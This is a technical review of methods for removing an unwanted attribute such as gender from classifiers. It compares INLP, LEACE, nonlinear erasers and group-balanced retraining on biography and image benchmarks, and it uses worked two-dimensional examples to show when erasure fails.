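The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a score is 1 for all men, 0 for three quarters of women and 4 for the other women. Both groups average 1, so a logistic regression would ignore the score. Yet a cutoff at 0.5 classifies every man and three quarters of the women correctly. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one group above the other. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness by accuracy, so LEACE can meet its own definition but not theirs.

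### The LEACE formula

An affine eraser multiplies the activation by a matrix **A** and adds a constant. The cross-covariance afterwards is $\mathbf{A}\Sigma_{xz}$, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when **A** sends $\Sigma_{xz}$ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the one that deletes everything. Belrose and colleagues choose the eraser with the smallest expected squared distance between the old and new activations:

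$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation over all examples.
- $\mathbf{W} = (\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, computed from the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xx}$ of the activations. It turns them into coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
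- $\mathbf{P}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $\mathbf{W}\Sigma_{xz}$, which contains the whitened directions correlated with *z*. For a binary attribute there is at most one.
- $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of **W**, which converts the result back to the original coordinates.

LEACE thus centres and whitens an activation, isolates the part correlated with gender, converts that part back and subtracts it.

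Whitening also explains why no other affine eraser makes a smaller change. It lets one write each original coordinate as a sum of uncorrelated parts, some correlated with *z* and the rest not. Any valid eraser has to drop the parts correlated with *z*. Since the parts are uncorrelated, their squared changes add up, so the smallest change comes from dropping those parts and leaving the rest alone. This reasoning applies to each original coordinate separately, so the same eraser is best however one weights the coordinates when measuring distance.

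For a binary attribute and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula reduces to

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}\;\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The fraction estimates how much gender signal an activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the difference between the group averages. Mean projection, the method that Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed, is simpler. It projects out $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ orthogonally, ignoring correlations between coordinates. This also makes the averages equal, so mean projection achieves linear guardedness too. In the two-coordinate example, where $s^2$ is the variance of *e*, the methods give different results:

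| Method | What remains of $(z+e,\; e)$ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\; 0)$ | $1+2s^2$ |
| Mean projection | $(0,\; e)$ | $1+s^2$ |
| LEACE | $(e,\; e)$ | $1$ |

LEACE uses the second coordinate to compute how much of the first is gender, and subtracts only that part. An orthogonal projection would have to delete the first coordinate entirely.

LEACE can remove useful information even when it changes the activations only slightly, because its formula doesn't use the profession labels. A later variant, SPLINCE, uses them to preserve the covariance between activations and task labels. Mean projection and LEACE discard the same direction, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so a new linear probe, fitted without a penalty on its weights, could do equally well after either one. LEACE has the advantage when the classifier or the later layers are not retrained, because it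 gives them activations closer to those they were trained on.

### Early results on the biographies

The papers that introduced INLP and LEACE both tested them on *Bias in Bios* with all 28 professions, using BERT activations. The gender gap in the table is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession.

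| Treatment | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gender gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, classifier refitted | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, before refitting | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

LEACE reduces accuracy much less than INLP does, but most of the gap returns when Belrose and colleagues refit the classifier. LEACE equalizes average activations for women and men overall, so a linear classifier's average scores are also equal. But the gap compares women and men in the same profession, whose average activations can still differ, and a refitted classifier can use those differences. INLP's smaller gap after refitting may come from training its probes within single professions, which is a difference in the labels used as much as in the algorithm.

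INLP does not always reduce accuracy. When Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by its word counts, INLP raised profession accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% and reduced the gap from 0.203 to 0.124.

These experiments are less extreme than the nurse-and-professor task, because the training data include men and women in the same professions. They also measure gaps between groups instead of worst-group accuracy, so they don't show how either eraser would compare with SHIFT.

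### How much else the erasers damage

The biographies test measures damage only to profession accuracy. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used a broader test in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeating part of the BERT experiment by Elazar and colleagues with all three erasers. They removed three grammatical properties in turn: a word's relation to the rest of the sentence, its fine-grained part of speech and its coarse part of speech. All figures are percentages, and those in brackets show word-prediction accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

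| Measurement | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 11.4 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Probe before erasure | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Probe after INLP | 9.7 | 10.8 | 33.9 |
| Probe after mean projection | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| Probe after LEACE | 14.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| Word prediction before erasure | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Word prediction after INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
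| Word prediction after mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| Word prediction after LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

All three erasers bring the probes' accuracy close to that of always guessing the most common class. INLP needs 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, while each of the other two methods needs 41, 45 and 12. If the model is the usual 768-dimensional BERT, 765 random projections leave almost nothing to predict from. For two of the three properties, the random deletions harm word prediction more than INLP does, so the fall in word prediction after INLP doesn't show that BERT was using those properties.

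This weakens one of the results in the first section. Elazar and colleagues found that removing fine-grained parts of speech with INLP reduced word prediction accuracy to 12%. With LEACE, accuracy falls only to 71%, while random deletion leaves it at 94%. BERT does use the property, but much of the original drop came from INLP itself.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then added the correct grammatical labels back to the erased activations. For every property, word prediction reached about 97% after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP it reached 87% to 97%, which suggests that INLP had also deleted information that the labels could not replace.

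LEACE preserves word prediction better than mean projection for all three properties, as expected when the rest of the model stays unchanged. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation, and adding LEACE if control tests reveal a problem. Two of them, Fokkens and Sommerauer, helped develop mean projection. They acknowledge that outliers can misdirect the projection by shifting a group's average. LEACE also depends on group averages, so outliers can affect it too.

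Small edits matter even more when someone edits every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit a new eraser there, and repeat through the last layer. They have to fit the erasers in order because each edit changes the activations in later layers. On LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, using LEACE to scrub part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal method, which is equivalent to mean projection when the attribute is binary, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from using word frequencies alone. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

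### What nonlinear probes still recover

INLP and LEACE protect only against linear probes. A nonlinear probe can still use differences that remain when the groups' average activations are equal. For example, women's activations may vary more than men's along some direction.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested how well a small neural network probe could still predict gender from 13 language models' representations of biographies after LEACE. The probe's accuracy averaged 74.3% and reached 88.9% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. They also tried removing the two directions in which the two genders' variances differed most after LEACE, a step they call covariance matching. This lowered the average to 68.7%, still 14.8 points above the 53.9% baseline.

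These figures probably understate what remains. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE but 60.6% after the further step of covariance matching. That step only deletes information, so the first probe must have missed some that remained.

Nonlinear traces matter less for the nurse-and-professor classifier because it is a linear probe. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the last layer of a binary classifier cannot use nonlinear information about the attribute. Nonlinear traces matter more when organizations share the activations, or when nonlinear layers follow the eraser.

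Nonlinear erasers are designed to remove these traces too. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) adapts INLP by training a neural network as the probe. The direction that most affects this probe's prediction differs between activations, so the method projects each activation along the probe's gradient at that activation. Unlike INLP, the method does not remove a whole dimension in each round.

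MANCE also follows the gradients of a nonlinear probe, but it limits the size of each step and restricts it to directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. This is meant to avoid activations that the model would never produce from real text. The strongest version, which first applies LEACE and covariance matching, reduced average gender accuracy to the floor of 53.9% and lowered profession accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. Fitting took about eight minutes on one GPU, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

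There are two reasons to doubt that gender had disappeared. First, MANCE makes up to 60 successive edits, and Avitan and colleagues used the test set to choose the edit that brought gender accuracy closest to the floor without costing more than five points of profession accuracy, which biases the result in the method's favour. Second, professions such as nurse and surgeon predict gender in these data. If profession accuracy has barely changed, it should still be possible to guess gender more accurately than the floor, so the gender probe has probably missed some remaining information about gender.

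*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which uses a linear projection for nonlinear erasure. LEOPARD looks for a subspace in which the entire distributions of men's and women's activations match, including their averages and variances. It works better after a first pass with LEACE, because trying to match whole distributions does not guarantee equal averages. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more gender information but also more of everything else.

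*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns each activation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the gender label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code can leave it out without making reconstruction worse.

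The following table gives approximate results on BERT activations from the biographies. Each paper uses its own probes, so small differences between their results mean little. FaRM, KRaM and Obliviator are earlier nonlinear erasers that the papers use for comparison.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
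| FaRM | 59% | 56% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56% | 51% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54% | 54% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% | Simai and colleagues |

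The loss of profession accuracy from nonlinear erasure has fallen quickly, from more than 20 points to about six. On activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the autoencoder left profession accuracy at 76% and gender accuracy at around 57%. Simai and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it needs no profession labels, but it still needs a gender label for every training example.

No nonlinear eraser offers a guarantee as usable as LEACE's. Simai and colleagues prove that their method works if the decoder reconstructs every activation perfectly and the code is fully independent of gender, but training on a finite dataset ensures neither condition. They also assume that gender is independent of all the other information in the activation, which is false when most nurses are women. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliable nonlinear erasure without heavy damage is computationally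 intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. They note that activations could, in the worst case, contain an attribute in encrypted form, which no practical probe could find and no eraser could target.

### The data an eraser needs

Both INLP and LEACE need activations paired with attribute labels, but the labels don't have to come from people. For concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues fitted their erasers to about four million tokens of general text, using part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger.

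LEACE uses the labels only to estimate $\Sigma_{xz}$. For a binary attribute, this means estimating the direction of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The average activation and the covariance matrix can be estimated from unlabelled text. Errors in these two estimates make the edit larger than necessary, but the group averages still become equal. An error in the direction of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ leaves some gender information in the activations.

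Labelled text from another source works to the extent that men and women differ along the same direction there as in the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and they warn that unrepresentative data can leave bias in place. Other text may still be a better source than the task's own training data, because $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the ambiguous set is also the difference between nurses and professors. An eraser fitted there would remove profession along with gender. Holstege and colleagues describe the same problem in images of cows on grass, where a probe for grassland may learn to detect horns.

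## Retraining on group-balanced data

Balanced retraining removes the correlation from the data rather than the attribute from the activations. If half the nurses and half the professors in the training data are men, gender does not predict profession, so relying on it no longer reduces the training loss. The method therefore needs labelled examples of male nurses and female professors. The oracle in the SHIFT experiment is a probe trained this way.

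Researchers have tested these methods mainly on two image datasets. In Waterbirds, the intended label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the unwanted attribute is the background. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of places, so that bird and background match in 95% of the training images. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the intended label is whether a person has blond hair, and the unwanted attribute is gender. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list the group sizes:

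| Dataset | Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 |

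### Rebalancing the whole training set

Subsampling keeps every example from the smallest group and randomly discards examples from the others until all groups are the same size. This shrinks Waterbirds from 4,795 training images to 224, and CelebA from 162,770 to 5,548. A network trained on the remaining images reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, using attribute labels for the training and validation images. Ordinary training, which uses no attribute labels, reached 74.9% and 46.9%. These figures come from a comparison of several methods in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by Kirichenko and colleagues.

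Weighting keeps all the data but makes examples from small groups count for more. With $m$ groups, and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, an example from that group gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{m\,n_g}$$

Weighting each training example by the inverse of its group's size makes every group contribute equally to the total loss. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sampling examples with probabilities proportional to these weights has the same effect on average. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 87.6% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA for balanced sampling, using attribute labels for the training and validation images.

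Weighting is less effective in large networks, which can fit every training example. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, the weighted total is too, whatever the weights, so the weights hardly affect which solution the network reaches. Qiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weighted training of such networks often reaches the same solution as ordinary training unless something limits how closely they fit the data. Kirichenko and colleagues go further and say that balanced sampling does not produce robust classifiers. The 87.6% result contradicts that, although it required careful tuning.

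Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from 2019, sets the weights by how badly the network does on each group, not by group size. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it after every batch:

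$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta L_{h}}}$$

The network then takes a training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The constant $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, one update sets their weights to 12%, 27%, 48% and 13%. Repeated updates compound, so a group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight, while a rare group that the network already classifies well gains little.

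Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, and it was the leading method for several years. Like subsampling and weighting, it needs an attribute label for every training image, or 162,770 labels for CelebA.

### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that most of this improvement is available without retraining the network. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

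1. Train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way, using only task labels.
2. Discard its last layer and run the rest of the network on held-out images that have attribute labels. The outputs are the features.
3. Subsample the held-out images to equal groups and fit a logistic regression to their features, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 with ten random subsamples and average the resulting weights.

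The held-out images come from the validation set, so each balanced subset has 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. The network produces 2,048 features, more than there are images, so the penalty is needed. Using attribute labels for only the validation images, retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on data with the training set's mix of groups fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is expected, since background and gender help predict the class on such data.

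Retraining works better when the images are new to the network. Jo and colleagues list only 90.2% and 80.7% for a balanced subset of the training images. The network has already fitted those images, including the rare ones, so a new last layer trained on them tends to weight the features much as the old one did.

Building a balanced subset also takes more attribute labels than the subset contains. To find the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, someone has to label the gender of all 3,056 blond people in it. Finding enough men and women who are not blond takes a few hundred more labels, so a balanced subset of 728 images requires about 3,400. Waterbirds requires far fewer, because its makers had already balanced the backgrounds within each kind of bird in the validation set.

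### Why the last layer can be enough

Refitting the last layer works only if the features already contain the intended signal. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether they do by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the ordinary Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images but 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey images, so the biased network had learned to recognise birds almost as well, and its errors came from the weight it gave to the background.

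They also found that the network's score for an image is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. When the contributions add in this way, a linear layer can reduce one and leave the other in place.

These networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds from it. A second experiment rules out this explanation by starting from untrained networks. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in its bottom half. The bottom half determines the label, but the digit matches it in 95% or 99% of the training images. A logistic regression fitted to the biased networks' features on balanced data identified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. Features from a network trained only on the digits did worse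 (61.4% for cars and trucks), so the biased networks must have learned about the bottom half during training. This method can fail when the digit always matches the label.

Other results show that some biases arise before the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When texture and shape matched different objects, one such network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They fit a new classifier to selected features from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

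The biographies are an easier case than any of these. Pythia-70M learned its representation from general text, not from the ambiguous set, so the biased labels could not have removed information about professions from it.

### Inferring the groups from errors

Labelling a whole training set is expensive, so other methods infer which examples belong to the small groups. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains a network normally and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. A network that relies on the background will misclassify landbirds on water, so an error suggests that the bird and the background don't match. JTT reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

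JTT trains without attribute labels but needs them on the validation set to choose its settings. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list a worst-group accuracy of 40.6% on CelebA when JTT has no attribute labels at all, below the 44.6% they measured for ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field use attribute labels to tune their settings, and argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to fit the classifier.

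Later methods also use a first network's predictions, but in different ways. Correct-N-Contrast uses them to find pairs of images that share a task label but probably differ in the attribute, then trains a second network to give both images similar features. With attribute labels for validation, it reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Automatic feature reweighting refits only the last layer, giving larger weights to examples that the first network did poorly on. Also with attribute labels for validation, it reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. SELF refits the last layer on examples that the network misclassified, or on which two versions of it disagreed. Qiao and colleagues list it at 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, with no attribute labels used for training or validation.

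An error can also mean that the task label is wrong, in which case these methods emphasise examples they should ignore. Jo and colleagues report that when 20% of the training labels in Waterbirds are flipped, worst-group accuracy drops to 14.7% for SELF and 6.0% for JTT. Group DRO, which has the true attribute labels but also gives more weight to high losses, drops to 54.3%. Scores on clean benchmarks therefore overstate how informative errors are in carelessly labelled data.

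### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods differ mostly in how they use a small number of attribute labels, or what they use instead. In the table, "tuning" means the method used attribute labels only to choose settings or which version of the network to keep.

| Method | Attribute labels, training set | Attribute labels, validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
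| Last-layer refitting (2022) | None | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| GSR (2025) | None | Weighting and tuning | 92.9% | 87.0% | Qiao and colleagues |
| POTER (2026) | None | Weighting and tuning | 90.9% | 90.4% | Jo and colleagues |
| POTER, no attribute labels (2026) | None | None | 89.3% | Not reported | Jo and colleagues |
| D2CP (2026) | None | Tuning | 90.8% | 91.8% | Zhao and colleagues |
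| SAGE (2026) | None | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |

GSR, the method of Qiao and colleagues, also refits only the last layer, but it uses the labelled images to set weights for other held-out images and fits the layer to those. For each held-out image, it estimates how a slightly larger weight would change the loss on the worst-performing groups, then adjusts the weight. Doing this for a whole network would take a lot of computation, but for one linear layer the calculation is exact. GSR improves on ordinary last-layer refitting by an average of one point over four datasets, though not on either of the two in the table.

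Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, computes weights before any training on the task. It takes a reference set of validation images from the small groups and, for each class, finds how to rearrange the training images to match that set with the least total movement. The solution assigns each training image a value $f_i$, which is high where training images are too common relative to nearby reference images. The image's weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. Measuring only how close each image is to the reference set works much less well (76.7% on Waterbirds), because many similar images can all be close to the same few reference images.

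The version of POTER without attribute labels uses the whole validation set as its reference and chooses settings by average accuracy. It loses only 1.6 points on Waterbirds, but that validation set was already balanced, with half of each kind of bird shown on water and half on land. This version therefore still benefits from the work that went into balancing the set. CelebA would be a harder test, because only 6% of the blond people in its validation set are men, about the same as in training.

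SAGE doesn't have this help. Luo and colleagues cluster the images of each class by their features in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and adapt an image generator to produce more images like those in the small clusters. They then refit the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. This works well if the unwanted attribute is one of the most visible differences between images. In a check made afterwards on CelebA, 98.2% of images were in a cluster dominated by the gender of the person shown. A less visible attribute might not produce such clusters.

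*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes D2CP, the retraining method closest to sparse-feature ablation. An image generator learns, without labels, to split each image into separate concepts, and a simple classifier learns the biased task from them. D2CP treats the concepts that most influence this classifier as the unwanted ones and uses them to guess attribute labels for group DRO, whereas in SHIFT a person decides which concepts are unwanted. D2CP's assumption would fail on a task where the intended signal is the easiest one to learn.

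Zhao and colleagues also replaced the guessed attribute labels with true ones in a simpler version of D2CP. This raised worst-group accuracy from 83.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds, but only from 88.7% to 89.8% on CelebA.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The five research groups it names report results from 86.5% to 91.4% for the same method, group DRO, on Waterbirds, and D2CP starts from a different pretrained network than the other methods. Even so, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has hardly changed since 2022. The progress has been in reducing the need for attribute labels, and methods that use none now come within about four points of last-layer refitting on both datasets.

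### How accuracy changes with the number of labels

Jo and colleagues varied the size of POTER's reference set on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with all 599 images, 91.1% with a quarter of them, and 89.8% with a tenth, or about 60 images. Accuracy barely changed, but even the smallest run used more than 60 group labels, because they still tuned the method on the worst-group accuracy of the full validation set. Tuning on fewer labels would be much less reliable. If a group has 133 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and with a quarter as many images the error doubles. POTER also retrains the whole network, so these results may not hold for last-layer refitting.

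Luo and colleagues did vary the number of images used for refitting the last layer, but only the generated ones, which have no attribute labels. For comparison, they refitted the same networks on one balanced set of real, labelled images:

| Dataset | Real images | Generated, small set | Generated, medium set | Generated, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.7% (532 images) | 84.1% (312) | 88.6% (468) | 85.9% (624) |
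| CelebA | 62.8% (728 images) | 80.2% (376) | 82.6% (564) | 79.5% (752) |

More images did not reliably help. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues got 62.8% with real images, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% from balanced subsets of the same size. Luo and colleagues left out the weight penalty and used one random subsample instead of averaging over ten. The networks also differed, but a gap of 25 points suggests that with a few hundred images, how the last layer is fitted matters more than small differences in their number. A comparison that gives the alternatives to SHIFT a small label budget would need to include both the weight penalty and the averaging.

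### The attribute is still there

Last-layer refitting leaves the attribute in the earlier layers. Group DRO might do better because it retrains the whole network with attribute labels. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this on CelebA. They froze each trained network, fitted a new last layer on the original biased data, and measured worst-group accuracy again. Separately, they continued training each whole network normally on the biased data for 30 more passes. They also trained a linear probe to predict gender from the features.

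| Method | Worst group, as trained | With a new last layer fitted on biased data | After more ordinary training | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 93.4% |
| Last-layer refitting | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| Last-layer refitting with penalty | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
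| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

Without the penalty, retraining on the biased data brings the results of every method close to those of ordinary training. Orgad and colleagues found the same on biographies when they refitted the final layer of a language model trained on balanced data.

Deng and colleagues propose the penalty as a remedy. During training, it pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. LEACE equalises the averages for men and women overall, in a single edit after training, whereas the penalty works within each class and only approximately. The penalty also requires attribute labels for the whole training set. With group DRO, it helps protect against a new last layer but hardly against further training, while with last-layer refitting the reverse is true. The 63.5% result with last-layer refitting varied widely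 between runs.

Updating a classifier on new data in which the unwanted attribute still correlates with the label can bring the bias back. A team that updates its classifier regularly would have to label the attribute in each new dataset and rebalance the data before retraining.

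## What happens when the attribute and the label coincide

Erasure and balanced retraining both need data in which gender and profession do not always match. In the ambiguous set, each biography's gender label is a copy of its profession label, so the gender labels give the classifier no new information.

Group-balanced retraining can't help in this case because two of the groups are empty. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would remove all the data, and neither weighting nor group DRO can give more weight to examples that don't exist.

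An eraser can run on such data, but it removes profession along with gender. If *z* equals *y* for every example, then $\Sigma_{xz}=\Sigma_{xy}$, so after LEACE a logistic regression trained on the edited ambiguous set can do no better than a constant guess at the profession. INLP fails more directly. Its first gender probe has the same inputs and labels as the profession classifier, so it is the same classifier, and INLP projects out the direction that classifier uses.

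The same problem affects more powerful erasers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited activations and the attribute, meaning that the activations contain no information about the attribute. When *z* equals *y*, they contain no information about *y* either. In simulated data, Simai and colleagues gradually varied how strongly one coordinate depended on the attribute. As the dependence increased, their nonlinear eraser lost more of that coordinate, while it preserved the independent coordinates almost perfectly.

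### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, *p* for profession and *g* for gender:

$$\mathbf{x}=(p,\,g),\qquad p=y+e_1,\qquad g=z+e_2$$

Here *y* is +1 for professors and −1 for nurses, *z* is +1 for men and −1 for women, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test data are balanced.

A classifier trained on the ambiguous set gives both coordinates equal weight, so its score is $p+g$. Male professors score 2 on average and female nurses −2, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it classifies 99.8% of them correctly. For female professors and male nurses, the two coordinates cancel on average, leaving only noise. Accuracy is 50% in these two groups and 74.9% overall.

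LEACE, fitted to the same data, removes the direction (1, 1) and keeps only $p-g$. In the ambiguous set, *y* and *z* cancel in this difference, which leaves $e_1-e_2$. A classifier trained on it has nothing to learn, so its weight is a sampling accident. On the balanced data, however, $p-g$ is informative, because it averages 2 for female professors and −2 for male nurses. The classifier gets 99.8% of these two groups right if its weight is positive and 0.2% if it is negative. Accuracy in the other two groups is 50% either way.

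Zeroing *g* instead leaves *p*, which identifies the profession with 97.7% accuracy in all four groups. Refitting the classifier on the ambiguous set then does no harm, because no gender signal remains. Two supervised methods do equally well with balanced data. In that data men and women differ only along *g*, so LEACE removes only *g*, and a classifier trained on the same data gives *g* no weight.

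Swapping *p* and *g* in the ambiguous set would leave the data looking the same, so no procedure that uses only these activations and labels can determine which coordinate to keep. That information has to come from outside. In feature ablation, it comes from a person who knows what *g* stands for. If that person ablated *p* by mistake, the classifier would be right about only 2.3% of female professors and male nurses.

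### Strong but imperfect correlation

Now let *y* and *z* have a correlation of 0.8, so they match for 90% of people. The covariance of **x** with *z* is then (0.8, 1). LEACE keeps only combinations of the coordinates that are uncorrelated with *z*, and the only one is $p-0.8g$. This is still somewhat correlated with profession, so a classifier can learn from it. On balanced data it averages 1.8 for female professors but only 0.2 for male professors, with a noise standard deviation of 0.64, so worst-group accuracy is 62.3%.

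A least-squares classifier trained on the unedited activations uses $p+0.33g$, and its worst-group accuracy is 89.9%. Erasure therefore lowers worst-group accuracy, and it also changes which groups are classified least accurately. Without erasure, these are female professors and male nurses. After LEACE, they are male professors and female nurses, who make up 90% of the training data.

| Correlation of *y* and *z* | What LEACE keeps | Worst group after LEACE | Worst group, untouched classifier |
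|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $p$ | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | $p-0.2g$ | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | $p-0.5g$ | 81.4% | 95.9% |
| 0.8 | $p-0.8g$ | 62.3% | 89.9% |
| 0.95 | $p-0.95g$ | 52.9% | 69.9% |
| 1 | $p-g$ | 50% at best | 50.0% |

INLP does worse still at a correlation of 0.8. A least-squares gender probe uses $g+0.33p$, and projecting this out leaves $p-0.33g$. If INLP stopped there, worst-group accuracy would be 89.9%, the same as for the untouched classifier, whose weight on $g$ has the opposite sign. But a new probe can still predict gender from $p-0.33g$ with 81% accuracy on the biased data, so INLP runs a second round and deletes the only remaining dimension.

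Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, use a similar two-dimensional picture of profession and gender to show how INLP's first step can make a fair classifier unfair. They also prove that the problem can arise even when the gender coordinate alone separates men from women perfectly, because a probe that maximises its margin (the distance to the closest examples) will still use profession if profession helps to separate those examples.

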